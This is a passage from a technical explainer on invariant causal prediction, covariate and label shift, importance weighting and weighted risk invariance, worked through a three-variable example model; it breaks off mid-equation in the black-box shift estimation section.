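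| Noise intervention | Multiplies a feature's noise by a factor or adds a shift to it | Each feature has an experiment to itself, and the factor's mean square is not 1, or the shift has a non-zero mean or some variance |
| Simultaneous noise intervention | Changes the noise of all features at once | One extra environment is enough if independent random factors or shifts, drawn from continuous distributions, act on the features |

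The simultaneous version suits cases where nobody controls exactly where a change acts, such as gene knockouts that also disturb other genes. It even allows changes in the coefficients that link the features.

The proof uses the fact that if a set omits a direct cause, its residual contains multiples of some features as well as N_Y. At least one of those features does not influence any of the others. An experiment on that feature alone changes only one term of the residual, so the residual's distribution changes and the set fails the test. For {Z} in the three-variable model, the residual is C + N_Y − 2Z/3, and the feature is Z. Fixing Z at 3 moves the mean of the residual from 0 to −2. The theorem requires an experiment on every feature because the user doesn't know in advance which one will play this role for each wrong set. These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, since widening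 C was enough in the three-variable model.

### Changes that cancel out

Peters and colleagues give two counterexamples to show why the conditions in the theorem are there. In the first, two causes A and B work against each other:

A = N_A  
B = −A + N_B  
Y = A + B + N_Y

A can represent the outdoor temperature, B the heating and Y the indoor temperature, all measured as deviations from their means. One experiment holds A at 0, and another holds B at 0. Without intervention, the heating offsets the weather, so Y equals N_B + N_Y. Y still equals N_B + N_Y when A is held at 0, and it equals N_A + N_Y when B is held at 0. Because N_A and N_B have the same distribution, Y has the same distribution in all three environments. The empty set therefore passes the test and ICP identifies no causes, even though both experiments acted on direct causes of Y. Holding the heating at 1 instead of its mean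 would have raised the mean of Y to 1 and ruled out the empty set.

The other counterexample applies to tests that compare only coefficients and variances, as both tests in the previous section do. Suppose an intervention multiplies the noise of C by a random factor whose square is 0.5 or 1.5 with equal probability. The factor's mean square is 1, so C still has variance 1, Y still has variance 2, and these tests keep the empty set. But the shape of Y's distribution has changed, and a test that compares whole distributions could detect this with enough data.

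*Active Invariant Causal Prediction* (Gamella and Heinze-Deml, 2020) gives another example, which amounts to adding an arrow from C to Z in the three-variable model, so that Z = C + Y + N_Z. The best predictor of Y from Z alone is now Z/2, with an error of 0.5, whatever the variance of C. If the user increases the variance of C, {Z} passes alongside {C}, and ICP returns nothing. {Z} passes because Z/2 is also the best predictor of Y from C and Z together, so C adds no information about Y once Z is known. No change in the distribution of C can make {Z} fail the test in this system, but a noisier laboratory machine would. If the variance of N_Z rises from 1 to 4 while C has variance 1, the best predictor from Z alone becomes Z/3.

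All these examples depend on exact numerical coincidences. Causal theorists usually exclude them by assuming faithfulness, meaning that variables are independent only when the causal structure makes them so. In Gamella and Heinze-Deml's example, C causes Y directly yet the two are independent given Z, which violates faithfulness, although they present the example as consistent with it. They conjecture that such coincidences have probability zero when the coefficients and variances come from a continuous distribution. Near-coincidences are more of a practical worry. If heating offsets 95% of a change in the weather, a tester would need a lot of data to detect the remaining 5%.

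### One intervention in the right place

Peters and colleagues' Theorem 3 shows that a single intervention can reveal every direct cause. The intervention acts only on the youngest direct cause, meaning one that does not influence any of the others, and changes its mean or the size of its noise. If every other direct cause directly influences the youngest one, and the coefficients and variances are drawn at random to exclude coincidences, this intervention identifies all the direct causes with probability one.

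For example, reversing the sign in the heating system gives B = A + N_B, while Y = A + B + N_Y as before. All the noises are standard normal, and B is the youngest cause. The table compares the intervention of raising the variance of N_B from 1 to 4 with that of raising the variance of N_A from 1 to 4.

| Feature set | Original | N_B widened | N_A widened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 0, error 6 | 0, error 9 | 0, error 18 |
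| {A} | 2A, error 2 | 2A, error 5 | 2A, error 2 |
| {B} | 1.5B, error 1.5 | 1.2B, error 1.8 | 1.8B, error 1.8 |
| {A, B} | A + B, error 1 | A + B, error 1 | A + B, error 1 |

When N_B widens, only {A, B} passes, so ICP returns both causes. When N_A widens, {A} also passes, because A's total effect on Y, direct and through B, is unchanged. ICP then returns only A.

The intervention on B also reveals A because B is correlated with A. A regression on B alone attributes some of A's effect to B, by an amount that depends on how closely B follows A. Intervening on B changes that amount, so {B} fails the test. Peters and colleagues point out that intervening on an effect of Y, by contrast, only rules out that effect, and that intervening on a variable unrelated to all the others reveals nothing about the causes.

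A well-placed change can also help when a hidden variable affects both the features and the outcome. In the previous section's example, C = H + N_C and Y = C + H + N_Y, and P(Y | C) changed when the variance of N_C rose. Peters and colleagues propose a weaker test, which checks only whether some coefficient γ gives Y − γC the same distribution in every environment. This residual equals (1 − γ)C + H + N_Y, so raising the variance of N_C changes its distribution unless γ is 1, the true coefficient. They prove that the test identifies all the causal coefficients for any number of features, if the features are not effects of Y and the second environment adds independent noise that varies in every direction of feature space. Standard instrumental-variable regression would need the second environment to shift the features' means, and with only two environments it could handle only one feature.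 But the weaker test is much harder to compute, because ordinary regression no longer finds the right coefficients and the user has to search for them.

### Adding and pooling environments

With unlimited data, adding a valid environment may enlarge the set of causes that ICP identifies but never shrinks it. A feature set that is invariant across five environments is also invariant across any four of them, so a fifth environment can remove sets from the list of those that pass but cannot add any. ICP identifies the features that all passing sets share, and removing sets from the list never reduces the number of shared features.

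With limited data, adding environments can make differences between them harder to detect. With ten environments and an overall significance level of 5%, each comparison in the Chow test has to reach the 0.5% level. If the total number of cases is fixed, adding environments also leaves fewer cases in each.

Pooling environments gives larger samples, but it can hide the differences that ICP relies on. For example, three clinics might differ only in the variance of C, which is 1 at the first, 0.5 at the second and 1.5 at the third. If an analyst pools equal numbers of cases from the second and third clinics, C has variance 1 in the pooled sample, the same as at the first clinic. The analyst has recreated the random-factor counterexample. A test based on coefficients and variances would keep every set, although it could have identified C from the three separate clinics.

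Peters and colleagues suggest deciding in advance, where possible, which environments to pool, for instance by keeping them separate when each has plenty of cases. Alternatively, the user can try several ways of pooling and use a stricter significance level to allow for the extra tests.

### Choosing the next experiment

Experiments are often expensive, so it helps to choose informative ones early. Gamella and Heinze-Deml turn ICP into a loop. In each round, the user intervenes on a variable, runs ICP on all the data so far, and uses the sets that pass its invariance test to pick the next variable. Sets that fail in one round don't need retesting, because no later environment can make them invariant. To keep ICP's guarantee over T rounds, each round uses a significance level of α/T.

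Their choices rest on rules that hold for nonlinear systems too, provided there are no coincidences of the kind above. After an intervention on a direct cause of Y, every set that passes contains that cause. After an intervention on a direct effect of Y, no set that passes contains the effect or anything downstream of it. The empty set passes only if no intervention has acted upstream of Y. From these rules they build three strategies, which can also work in combination:

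- The Markov strategy considers only variables in the Markov blanket of Y, which consists of its direct causes, its direct effects and the other direct causes of those effects. A regression on ordinary data estimates this group.
- The empty-set strategy checks whether the latest intervention changed the distribution of Y. If not, the variable is not upstream of Y, and the user never intervenes on it again.
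- The ratio strategy skips, for the current round, any variable that appears in fewer than half of the passing sets, because a direct cause always appears in at least half of them.

In the three-variable model, suppose the user intervenes on Z first. The distribution of Y does not change, so the empty-set strategy drops Z. The ratio strategy also skips Z, because the only sets that pass are the empty set and {C}. Both strategies choose C next, and ICP finds the cause in the second round. The Markov strategy does not help here, because the Markov blanket contains both C and Z.

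Gamella and Heinze-Deml tested these strategies on random linear systems, with randomly chosen targets as the baseline. With unlimited data and 15 variables, combining the Markov and ratio strategies found the causes in the fewest interventions. With 12 variables and 10, 100 or 1,000 cases per intervention, the empty-set strategy did consistently well. The Markov strategy made fast early progress but often stalled, because its initial regression had missed a cause and it never intervened on that variable. Random choice was slow but among the most reliable options over 50 rounds, since statistical errors could not affect its choice of targets.

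They also compared their ICP method with ABCD, a Bayesian strategy for choosing experiments. Both methods started with 1,000 ordinary cases and received 10 cases per intervention. ABCD's early answers were closer to the truth, while ICP often returned nothing at first. ABCD's later answers still included false causes, whereas ICP kept its error rate below the chosen 10% and came close to recovering the exact set of causes.

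Most of these simulations used very strong interventions, which shifted a variable by 10 when its noise had a standard deviation of at most 1. With shifts of 5 and only 10 cases per intervention, the empty-set strategy did worse than both the ratio strategy and random choice in later rounds. A plausible reason is that it sometimes failed to detect an intervention's effect on Y and permanently dropped a true cause.

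### How large should a change be?

A larger change in the right place makes wrong sets easier to reject. In the previous section's example, where the variance of C rose from 1 to 4, the Chow test needed about 190 cases per environment to reject {Z} reliably. By the same standard, it would need roughly 4,900 cases for a rise to 1.5 and only about 20 for a rise to 16. But large changes are riskier, because a mechanism that is stable over a modest range may behave differently outside it. If a change acts only on Z, ICP will not find C, however large the change is.

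Zheng and Teng (2026) argue in *Distribution Shift Is Key to Learning Invariant Prediction* that when training environments differ greatly, even a model trained only to minimise its average error ends up close to the invariant predictor. This would explain why such training sometimes beats methods designed for changing environments.

Their main theorem considers E training environments. It measures the difference between two environments by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and grows as they diverge, and it assumes that this divergence is at most α for every pair. In each environment, the outcome must be an exact function of the features. (A second theorem allows noisy labels in two-class problems.) The theorem then states that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the share of environments in which the learned function is far from the true one is at most

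(1 − σ) + √(log(1/δ) / (2E)), where σ = (α + log 2) / log(E − 1)

A larger α makes σ larger and the bound smaller. However, α cannot exceed log((E − 1)/2), so α = 3 requires at least 42 environments, and three environments allow no shift.

The proof does not establish this bound because it relies on Fano's lemma, which gives a minimum for the average probability of error, and the theorem requires a maximum. Even with a correct proof, the theorem would not support the claim, because α is only an upper limit on the differences between environments. Forty-two identical environments also satisfy a limit of 3, so the theorem would guarantee the same accuracy for them.

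The claim therefore rests on the examples and experiments. Zheng and Teng analyse a system that matches the three-variable model when its causal coefficient is 1. If N_Y has variance b and N_Z has variance c, least squares gives Z a weight of b/(b + c), which is 1/2 when both variances are 1. As c grows, the weight on Z shrinks and the predictor approaches C. But this happens within a single environment, without any shift, because Z becomes too noisy to be useful.

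In their regression experiment, Zheng and Teng trained one model on three environments, in which the variances of C and N_Z were 1, 2 and 3, and another on thirty, in which these variances ran from 1 to 30. The model trained on thirty came closer to the true one. The comparison cannot separate the effects of having more environments, larger differences between them and more noise in Z on average. The formula for pooled least squares suggests that the noise explains the improvement. With b fixed at 1, the weight on Z depends only on the average of c, and is 0.33 for the three environments and 0.06 for the thirty. A single environment with c = 15.5, the average over the thirty, also gives 0.06. The published code scales the noise of Y along with the others, although the text keeps it constant. Scaling it would make the environments invalid for ICP.

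Their other experiment used Colored MNIST, a two-class version of the handwritten digits in which colour is linked to the label. Shape alone can predict at most 75% of the labels, because a quarter of them are deliberately wrong. In one pair of training environments, colour disagreed with the label in 10% of images in the first environment and 50% in the second. In the other pair, the rates were 10% and 20%. The test environment reversed the link, with 90% disagreement. Ordinary training reached 49.5% test accuracy with the 10% and 50% pair, and 28.3% with the 10% and 20% pair. Swapping the colours of the test images changed accuracy by 27 percentage points for the first model and 57 for the second, so the model trained on the more different environments relied less on colour.

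Here too, the average strength of the link between colour and label changed along with the size of the shift. Colour agreed with the label in 70% of training images in the more different pair, making it a less accurate predictor than shape at its best, and in 85% in the more similar pair, making it a more accurate one. Ordinary training would therefore favour shape in the first case and colour in the second, even if the differences between environments had no effect on it. Training on two identical environments, each with 70% agreement, would remove the shift without changing the average, and so would show whether the shift or the average explains the result. Zheng and Teng do not report that comparison.

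## What does shifting the input distribution reveal?

Changing the distribution of C was enough for ICP to identify C as the cause of Y. A tester can use the same kind of change to see whether a finished model stays accurate on a different mix of cases. A loss of accuracy means different things depending on whether the inputs are causes or effects of the outcome, and on how well the model fitted before the change.

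### Causal and anticausal prediction

If X causes Y, then P(Y | X) is the mechanism of Y. A change in P(X) is no reason to expect a change in P(Y | X), because cause and mechanism are independent. A hospital with many smokers will see more lung cancer, but the risk for a given smoker should be about the same as elsewhere.

In their 2012 paper, Schölkopf and colleagues call the opposite case, where Y causes X, anticausal prediction. Reading handwriting is an example, because the writer's intention to write a 7 produces the image. If P(X) changes here, then P(Y) or the mechanism P(X | Y) must have changed too, and a change in either usually alters P(Y | X). (In the chest X-ray example, a different P(Y) was enough.)

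The paper illustrates this with a uniform cause and uniform noise. For example, let Y be uniform between 0 and 1, and let X be Y plus noise uniform between −0.25 and 0.25. If X = 1, Y must lie between 0.75 and 1, so the best estimate of Y is 0.875. Now let Y be uniform between 0 and 2. If X = 1, Y can lie anywhere from 0.75 to 1.25, so the best estimate rises to 1, although X still depends on Y in the same way.

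The causal direction also determines what a tester can learn from new inputs without outcomes. Wu, Gong and colleagues (2022), in *On causality in domain adaptation and semi-supervised learning*, studied learning from m old cases with outcomes and n new cases without them, assuming that the learner knows the correct family of models. When X causes Y (the causal direction), the new inputs do not improve prediction. The old cases improve it only if P(Y | X) has stayed the same, in which case the avoidable error shrinks like 1/m. When Y causes X (the anticausal direction), the new inputs help, and the avoidable error typically shrinks like 1/n. So when X causes Y, a tester can learn from a hospital's patient records that P(X) has changed, but needs outcomes to find out whether P(Y | X) has changed too.

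Discussions of covariate shift sometimes overlook whether the inputs cause the outcome or result from it. Liu, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation*, give the example of hospitals that serve different demographic groups while the relationship between symptoms and disease stays the same. But symptoms are effects of disease, so if one hospital's patients are older and have the disease more often, the same symptom is stronger evidence of it there. The example works only if the model's inputs include age, a cause of the disease, as well as the symptoms.

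### Moving the mean of C

The three-variable model has the same structure, with C in place of age and Z in place of the symptom. Suppose the mean of C moves from 0 to 3, so C = 3 + N_C, while the equations for Y and Z stay the same.

| Predictor | Error before | Error after |
|---|---|---|
| Cause-only, C | 1 | 1 |
| Two-feature, (C + Z)/2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Effect-only, 2Z/3 | 0.667 | 1.667 |

The effect-only predictor fails because it shrinks every reading towards 0, the old mean of Y. This shrinkage made sense in the original population, where a high reading was often partly noise. After the shift, the mean of Y is 3, and the best rule based on Z is 1 + 2Z/3. For patients with a reading of 3, the old rule predicts a severity of 2, but their average severity is now 3. This bias of 1 adds 1 to the mean squared error.

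To see which models this test can catch, take any rule of the form aC + bZ. Its error is

Y − aC − bZ = (1 − a − b)C + (1 − b)N_Y − bN_Z

Moving the mean of C from 0 to m adds (1 − a − b)²m² to the mean squared error, so the test detects only whether the two weights add up to 1. Least squares fits weights that add up to 1 whenever it has both features, because otherwise C would still help to predict the error. The shift therefore raises the error of the fitted model that uses only the effect, but not of the one that uses both the cause and the effect.

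If only the population will change, (C + Z)/2 is the better choice, with half the error of the cause-only predictor. Only a change to Z, as in the previous section, exposes that (C + Z)/2 relies on Z.

The result is also less clear-cut for models that are not least-squares fits. The raw reading Z, which puts weight 0 on C and 1 on Z, passes with an error of 1 in both environments, although it does not use the cause. A developer who penalises large coefficients might end up with 0.8C, which uses only the cause but fails because its error rises from 1.04 to 1.4. Small shifts also reveal little. Moving the mean of C to 1 adds only 0.11 to the error of 2Z/3.

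Even a least-squares model that uses only the causes of Y as inputs can fail when there are hidden variables. In the earlier example with a hidden H, where C = H + N_C and Y = C + H + N_Y, least squares predicts Y as 1.5C, with an error of 1.5. The causal function, which has a coefficient of 1 and so predicts Y as C, has an error of 2. If an intervention raises the mean of C by 3, the least-squares error rises to 3.75, while the causal function's error stays at 2. For shifts smaller than about 1.4, least squares is still more accurate. This fits a general result discussed in *A causal framework for distribution generalization* (Christiansen, Pfister and colleagues, 2020): the causal function has the lowest worst-case error if interventions on X can be arbitrarily strong, but other predictors can beat it if the interventions are bounded.

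### When the model fits badly

A model can also fail after an input shift because it was only a local approximation. Suppose Y = C² exactly, with C uniform between 0 and 1, and a developer fits a straight line. The best line is C − 1/6, with a mean squared error of 1/180, or about 0.006. If C is then uniform between 2 and 3, the line's error rises to about 17.3, even though the mechanism has not changed and C is the only cause of Y. Always predicting the new average of Y would give an error of only 2.1.

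Refitting the line does not show what went wrong. The best line for the new range is 5C − 37/6, again with an error of 1/180. A tester who compared the two slopes, 1 and 5, could easily conclude that the effect of C had become five times stronger.

*Models as Approximations II* (Buja, Berk and colleagues, 2016) defines a fitted quantity, such as a slope, as well specified if it does not depend on the distribution of X. *Models as Approximations I* (2014) proves that least-squares slopes meet this condition exactly when the expected value of Y is a linear function of X.

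The definition leads to a check that needs only one environment. The analyst gives extra weight to cases near one value of a feature, refits the model, and repeats this for other values. Weights that depend only on X do not change P(Y | X), so if the slope changes by more than sampling error, the model is misspecified. Buja and colleagues applied this check to counts of homeless people in Los Angeles census tracts. The coefficient for the percentage of minority residents was negative when tracts with few minority residents got more weight and positive when tracts with many did. In the example with Y = C², fitting the lower and upper halves of the original data separately gives slopes of 0.5 and 1.5, so the developer could have found the problem before the distribution of C shifted.

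Comparing cases with the same C in both environments would be a more direct check, but the ranges 0 to 1 and 2 to 3 don't overlap. Without some assumption about the shape of the curve, we cannot tell whether one curve runs through both datasets or the mechanism changed. Christiansen and colleagues show that prediction needs strong assumptions of this kind whenever interventions push X outside its training range. Their method assumes that the function continues in a straight line. For Y = C², it predicts 2C − 1 beyond C = 1, which gives an error of 6.2 between 2 and 3. This is much better than 17.3 but still worse than predicting the new average.

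### Importance weighting

When the two ranges do overlap, a developer can refit the model to suit the new inputs without any new outcomes. Importance weighting gives each training case the weight

w(x) = P′(x) / P(x)

where P is the old distribution of the inputs and P′ the new one. The developer then minimises the weighted average of the squared errors. A type of patient who is three times as common at the new hospital counts three times as much. If P(Y | X) is the same in both places, this weighted average is an unbiased estimate of the error at the new hospital.

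Suppose Y = C² again, but the training data cover the whole range from 0 to 3. The ordinary least-squares line is 3C − 1.5, and its error on cases between 2 and 3 is 0.45. Importance weighting for that range gives cases inside it a weight of 3 and all others a weight of 0. The weighted fit is 5C − 37/6, which reduces the error on that range to 1/180.

Weighting helped because a straight line was the wrong model. Gogolashvili, Zecchin and colleagues (2023), in *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?*, trace this point to Shimodaira, who analysed the method in 2000. Weighting is unnecessary if the family of models includes the true function, because ordinary fitting finds it with enough data. Otherwise, different weights lead to different approximations. Gogolashvili and colleagues show that this also holds for kernel ridge regression, which can fit many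 kinds of curve. This distinction also explains why unlabelled inputs are useful here, although Wu and colleagues found them useless in the causal direction. Wu and colleagues assume a correct family of models, whereas in importance weighting the new inputs determine where an incorrect model should fit best.

Reweighting requires training cases wherever the new environment has cases. If the training data stop at C = 1 and the new cases start at C = 2, no training cases can be reweighted to represent the new ones. Even when the two distributions overlap, the overlap is not always enough. If the mean of a standard normal C moves from 0 to 3, both distributions cover every value, but most new cases lie where training cases are rare. The average squared weight is then e⁹, or about 8,100. The usual formula for effective sample size divides the number of cases by this average, so 10,000 training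 cases have an effective sample size of little more than one. For a shift of 1, the effective sample size is about 3,700.

Several methods accept some bias to avoid such extreme weights. *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024) describes Shimodaira's proposal to raise the weights to a power between 0 (no correction) and 1 (full correction). Zhang, Xie and Zhang (2026), in *Handling covariate shift by model averaging*, average fits with different degrees of correction and add a penalty that keeps the result close to ordinary least squares when the model is correct. Liu and colleagues estimate the ratio of the new distribution to a mixture of the old and new ones. This ratio cannot become infinite, and they cap it before converting it back to ordinary weights. In simulations for *Estimating Unbounded Density Ratios* (2025), the unweighted fit sometimes beat the weighted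 ones even when the true density ratio was known.

Importance weighting cannot correct for a change in P(Y | X). In the shifted three-variable model, weighting the old cases by Z still gives the prediction 2Z/3, because that is the expected value of Y at every value of Z in the old data. The error after the shift therefore remains 1.667.

A tester can use this limitation to separate poor fit from a changed P(Y | X). The weighted average of a model's old errors forecasts its new error if P(Y | X) has not changed. For the line 3C − 1.5, the forecast for the range from 2 to 3 is 0.45, which matches the actual error, so poor fit explains all of the error. For 2Z/3, the forecast is 0.667 and the actual error is 1.667. The extra 1 comes from the change in P(Y | Z). The forecast becomes unreliable when the weights are extreme.

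### Covariate shift in a subset of the features

Covariate shift requires P(Y | X) to stay the same when X includes all the features, which is a strong assumption if some of them are effects of Y. In *Invariant Models for Causal Transfer Learning*, Rojas-Carulla, Schölkopf and colleagues (2018) require this only for some subset S of the features. They assume that P(Y | S) is the same across the training environments and in the new one, and they predict Y from S alone. The training data can show that P(Y | S) differs between training environments, but not whether it changes in the new one.

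Their main theorem is that, when Y is linearly related to the features in S, the best predictor based on S has the lowest worst-case error of any predictor across all environments that share P(Y | X_S). In some of these environments the other features add no information about Y, so using them cannot guarantee a lower error. The predictor based on S can be less accurate than others when the shift is milder. In the three-variable model with S = {C}, the best predictor based on C has an error of 1 in all these environments, while (C + Z)/2 has an error of 0.5 as long as only C shifts.

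The user has to find the subset S. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues test every subset for invariance, as ICP does, but then choose the passing subset that predicts best instead of taking the intersection. When only C has shifted, ICP reports C alone, while their method picks both features. If all the environments are identical, ICP returns the empty set, which is useless for prediction, and their method uses every feature. Choosing the most predictive subset is sensible if future changes will resemble past ones. If the mechanism of Z later changes, the user will have chosen the wrong subset, with no sign of the problem in the training data.

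One of their suggested tests can miss the shift in this section. For normal data, they propose Levene's test, which compares the variances of the residuals across environments, and they argue that the means are zero if the regression includes an intercept. But an intercept fitted to the pooled data makes only the overall mean zero. With equal numbers of cases from before and after the shift in C, the residuals of a pooled regression on Z have a variance of 0.73 in both environments, but their means are −0.29 and 0.29. Levene's test would keep {Z}, while a test that also compares the means could reject it. Their other proposal, a general test of whether the residuals depend on the environment, can detect this difference in means.

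### Weighted risk invariance

A model that uses only the right features can still have different errors in different environments. In the earlier example, where outcomes were noisier at extreme values of C, the correct predictor's error rose from 1 to 4, so a training method that rewards equal errors across environments would penalise it.

Wong, Gleason and colleagues (2024), in *Weighted Risk Invariance*, address this problem (they are not the team behind the sepsis study). They call a change in the distribution of the invariant features, such as a different share of smokers, an invariant covariate shift. Their solution is to weight each case's loss by how common its invariant features are in the other environment. For environments 1 and 2 and a model f, they compare

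R₁₂ = E₁[p₂(x_inv) · loss] and R₂₁ = E₂[p₁(x_inv) · loss]

where x_inv stands for the invariant features, p₁ and p₂ are their densities in the two environments, and E₁ and E₂ are averages over the cases in each. If f uses only invariant features, its expected loss at a given x_inv is the same in both environments. Both quantities then equal the integral of p₁ × p₂ × expected loss, so they must be equal. In the example with noisier extremes, both weighted errors are about 0.14.

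The main result is the converse for linear regression with normal noise, where the other features are effects of Y and their relation to Y varies between environments. If there are more environments than such features, and the environments are in general position (no coincidence makes the equations degenerate), then any linear model with equal weighted errors must give these features zero weight. Wong and colleagues prove that general position has probability 1 if the weights are density ratios. They only conjecture this for the densities themselves, which their practical method uses as weights, as in the formulas above.

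The theorem does not help identify bad models when only the input distribution changes. With C as the invariant feature, moving its mean from 0 to 3 leaves P(Y, Z | C) unchanged, so every model based on C and Z has the same expected loss at each value of C in both environments. All three predictors therefore pass the weighted comparison, including 2Z/3, which failed the unweighted one. Weighting avoids rejecting a good model because C shifted, but it also means the shift can't be used to detect a bad one.

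A developer also doesn't know the invariant features in advance, so Wong and colleagues alternate between fitting the predictor and estimating the densities. This procedure isn't guaranteed to converge. They tested their method on two versions of Colored MNIST in which some digits have noisier labels than others. In the second version, the mix of digits also differs between environments. They compared the method with ordinary training, invariant risk minimization (IRM), which seeks features with the same best predictor in every environment, and VREx, which penalises differences in error between environments.

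| Method | Test accuracy, same mix of digits | Test accuracy, different mixes |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 53.8% | 51.1% |
| IRM | 67.2% | 61.3% |
| VREx | 67.4% | 58.2% |
| Weighted risk invariance | 75.1% | 74.7% |

VREx lost about nine percentage points when the mix of digits differed, while weighted risk invariance lost almost none. On a simplified version of the data with different mixes, VREx penalised a model that used only the digit more than one that used only the colour, so it favoured the wrong model.

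The advantage nearly disappeared on five real-image datasets, where weighted risk invariance averaged 62.5% and ordinary training averaged 62.0%. In all these experiments, Wong and colleagues selected their models using validation data from the test environment. A developer preparing a model for an unknown hospital would not have such data.

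## What does forcing a shift in the outcome reveal?

An input shift changes the outcome Y only through Y's causes. A tester can also change the distribution of Y directly, either by forcing Y, which cuts its link to its causes, or by resampling, which keeps P(X | Y) unchanged. These two methods can affect a model very differently even when they produce the same new P(Y).

Suppose a model estimates the wear of a machine's bearings from the machine's age and vibration. An engineer can test it by fitting worn bearings to randomly chosen machines, which forces the outcome, or by picking more machines with worn bearings from the existing fleet, which resamples it. Most of the machines with worn bearings are old in the resampled test, as they are in the fleet, but in the forced test they are no older on average than the other machines.

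### The same new outcomes, different errors

In the three-variable model, Y is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 2, written N(0, 2). Forcing replaces Y = C + N_Y with a draw independent of C, and Z still equals Y + N_Z. After resampling, C given Y still has mean Y/2 and variance 1/2. The table gives the mean squared errors.

| Predictor | Before | Y forced to N(0, 2) | Y forced to N(3, 2) | Y resampled to N(3, 2) |
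|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cause-only, C | 1 | 3 | 12 | 3.25 |
| Two-feature, (C + Z)/2 | 0.5 | 1 | 3.25 | 1.0625 |
| Effect-only, 2Z/3 | 0.667 | 0.667 | 1.667 | 1.667 |

The cause-only predictor, which was unaffected by the input shift, now does worst because it relies on the mechanism of Y, which forcing removes. Once C and Y are independent, the error Y − C has variance 2 + 1 = 3, and moving the mean of Y to 3 adds 9 to the squared error. Always predicting 0 would give errors of 2 and 11 in the two forced tests, so using C is worse than using no features. Resampling raises the error less because cases with high Y still tend to have high C. When Y averages 3, C averages 1.5, and the bias of 1.5 adds 2.25 to the error.

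The effect-only predictor has the same error in both N(3, 2) tests because Z depends only on Y. It had the same error after the input shift, which also moved the mean of Y to 3.

For any rule aC + bZ, moving the mean of Y from 0 to m adds (1 − b)²m² to the error if the tester forces Y, and (1 − a/2 − b)²m² if the tester resamples. The error of the raw reading Z, with a = 0 and b = 1, stays at 1 in both tests. Least squares never gives a noisy reading full weight, so all three fitted predictors get worse when the mean of Y moves. A rise in error therefore doesn't by itself prove that a model uses the wrong features.

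### When P(Y) does not change

Forcing Y to N(0, 2) doesn't change its distribution, but it doubles the error of the two-feature predictor. A hospital would not notice the intervention by tracking the severity of its patients' illness or by comparing severity with the laboratory reading, because the intervention changes only relations that involve C. For example, the correlation between C and Z falls from 0.58 to 0, which the hospital could see without knowing any outcomes.

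Something similar can happen without an experiment. A contaminated batch of food may make people ill regardless of their usual risk factors, and if there are fewer ordinary cases than usual at the time, the total may barely change.

ICP requires that nobody intervenes on Y. If a user violates this by comparing the original data with data in which Y has been forced to N(0, 2), the empty set and {Z} pass the invariance test, while {C} and {C, Z} fail. ICP then reports no causes, which is harmless. But a user who also rules out features that appear in no passing set would rule out C, the only actual cause.

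Testers can rarely make people ill, but they can sometimes imitate forcing by resampling on Y and a set of its causes, C, together. Each case gets the weight P′(Y)/P(Y | C), where P′(Y) is the desired new distribution. Suppose 80 of 100 high-risk patients and 20 of 100 low-risk patients are ill, and the tester wants the illness rate to be 50% in both groups. An ill high-risk patient gets a weight of 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 and a healthy one 0.5/0.2 = 2.5, so the high-risk group counts as 50 ill and 50 healthy people. In the low-risk group, the two weights are swapped. Risk then no longer predicts illness, as if the tester had assigned illness by coin toss. This works only if C includes every cause of Y that is related to the model's other inputs. Each group also needs enough ill and healthy patients, since otherwise a few cases get very large weights.

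### Correcting for label shift

When P(Y) changes and P(X | Y) does not, a developer can update the model without refitting it. By Bayes' rule, the new conditional distribution is

P′(Y | X) = P(X | Y) P′(Y) / P′(X)

and the old data give P(X | Y) = P(Y | X) P(X) / P(Y). Substituting this, and dropping P(X)/P′(X) because it does not depend on Y, leaves

P′(Y | X) ∝ P(Y | X) · P′(Y) / P(Y)

The developer multiplies each outcome's old probability by how much more common that outcome has become, then rescales the probabilities so they add up to 1.

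Schölkopf and colleagues derived this correction in 2012 for the case where Y causes X, because the independence of cause and mechanism gives a reason to expect P(X | Y) to stay the same. They described the required assumption as "not clear" for the case where X causes Y. In that case, a new P(Y) could come from a change in P(X) or in P(Y | X), and the developer first has to find out which.

When the mean of Y moves from 0 to 3 in the three-variable model, the correction adds 1.5 times the variance that remains in Y once the features are known to each predictor. The cause-only predictor becomes C + 1.5, the two-feature predictor becomes (C + Z)/2 + 0.75, and the effect-only predictor becomes 2Z/3 + 1.

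| Predictor | Resampled, uncorrected | Resampled, corrected | Forced, uncorrected | Forced, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cause-only | 3.25 | 1 | 12 | 5.25 |
| Two-feature | 1.0625 | 0.5 | 3.25 | 1.5625 |
| Effect-only | 1.667 | 0.667 | 1.667 | 0.667 |

After resampling, the correction is exact, and every predictor returns to its original error. After forcing, the correction is right for a predictor that uses only Z, because P(Z | Y) has not changed, but wrong for any predictor that uses C, because P(C | Y) has changed. The corrected two-feature predictor has more than twice the error of the corrected effect-only predictor, although it uses more information. If forcing leaves P(Y) the same, the correction factor is 1, so the correction has no effect.

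A developer who knows that somebody forced Y can divide by P(Y | C) instead of P(Y):

P′(Y | C, Z) ∝ P(Y | C, Z) · P′(Y) / P(Y | C)

Forcing a shift in the outcome removes what the model had inferred about Y from C. In the example, the prediction changes from (C + Z)/2 to 2Z/3 + 1, which no longer depends on C.

### Estimating the new P(Y) without labels

The correction needs P′(Y), but a hospital that has just installed a model may not yet have any confirmed diagnoses from which to estimate it. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) describes a pneumonia model trained on data in which 0.1% of patients had the disease. In January, the model suddenly flags 5% of patients. The true rate is probably not 5%, since the model misses some cases and raises some false alarms.

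Their method, black-box shift estimation, works out the true rate from the model's known mistakes. It needs labelled old data, unlabelled new data and a classifier, which can be inaccurate or badly calibrated. The method makes three assumptions:

- P(X | Y) is the same in the old and new data.
- Every class in the new data also occurs in the old data.
- The classifier's confusion matrix, which records how often each prediction goes with each true class, is invertible. With two classes, this means that the classifier flags ill and healthy patients at different rates.

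Suppose 10% of patients in the old data were ill, and the classifier flagged 80% of the ill and 5% of the healthy. This gives the following confusion matrix, in shares of all patients.

| | Ill | Healthy |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 0.08 | 0.045 |
| Not flagged | 0.02 | 0.855 |

At a new hospital, the classifier flags 35% of patients. Let w₁ be the ratio of the new share of ill patients to the old one, and w₀ the same ratio for healthy patients. If P(X | Y) has not changed, each column of the matrix simply grows or shrinks by its ratio, so

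0.08w₁ + 0.045w₀ = 0.35  
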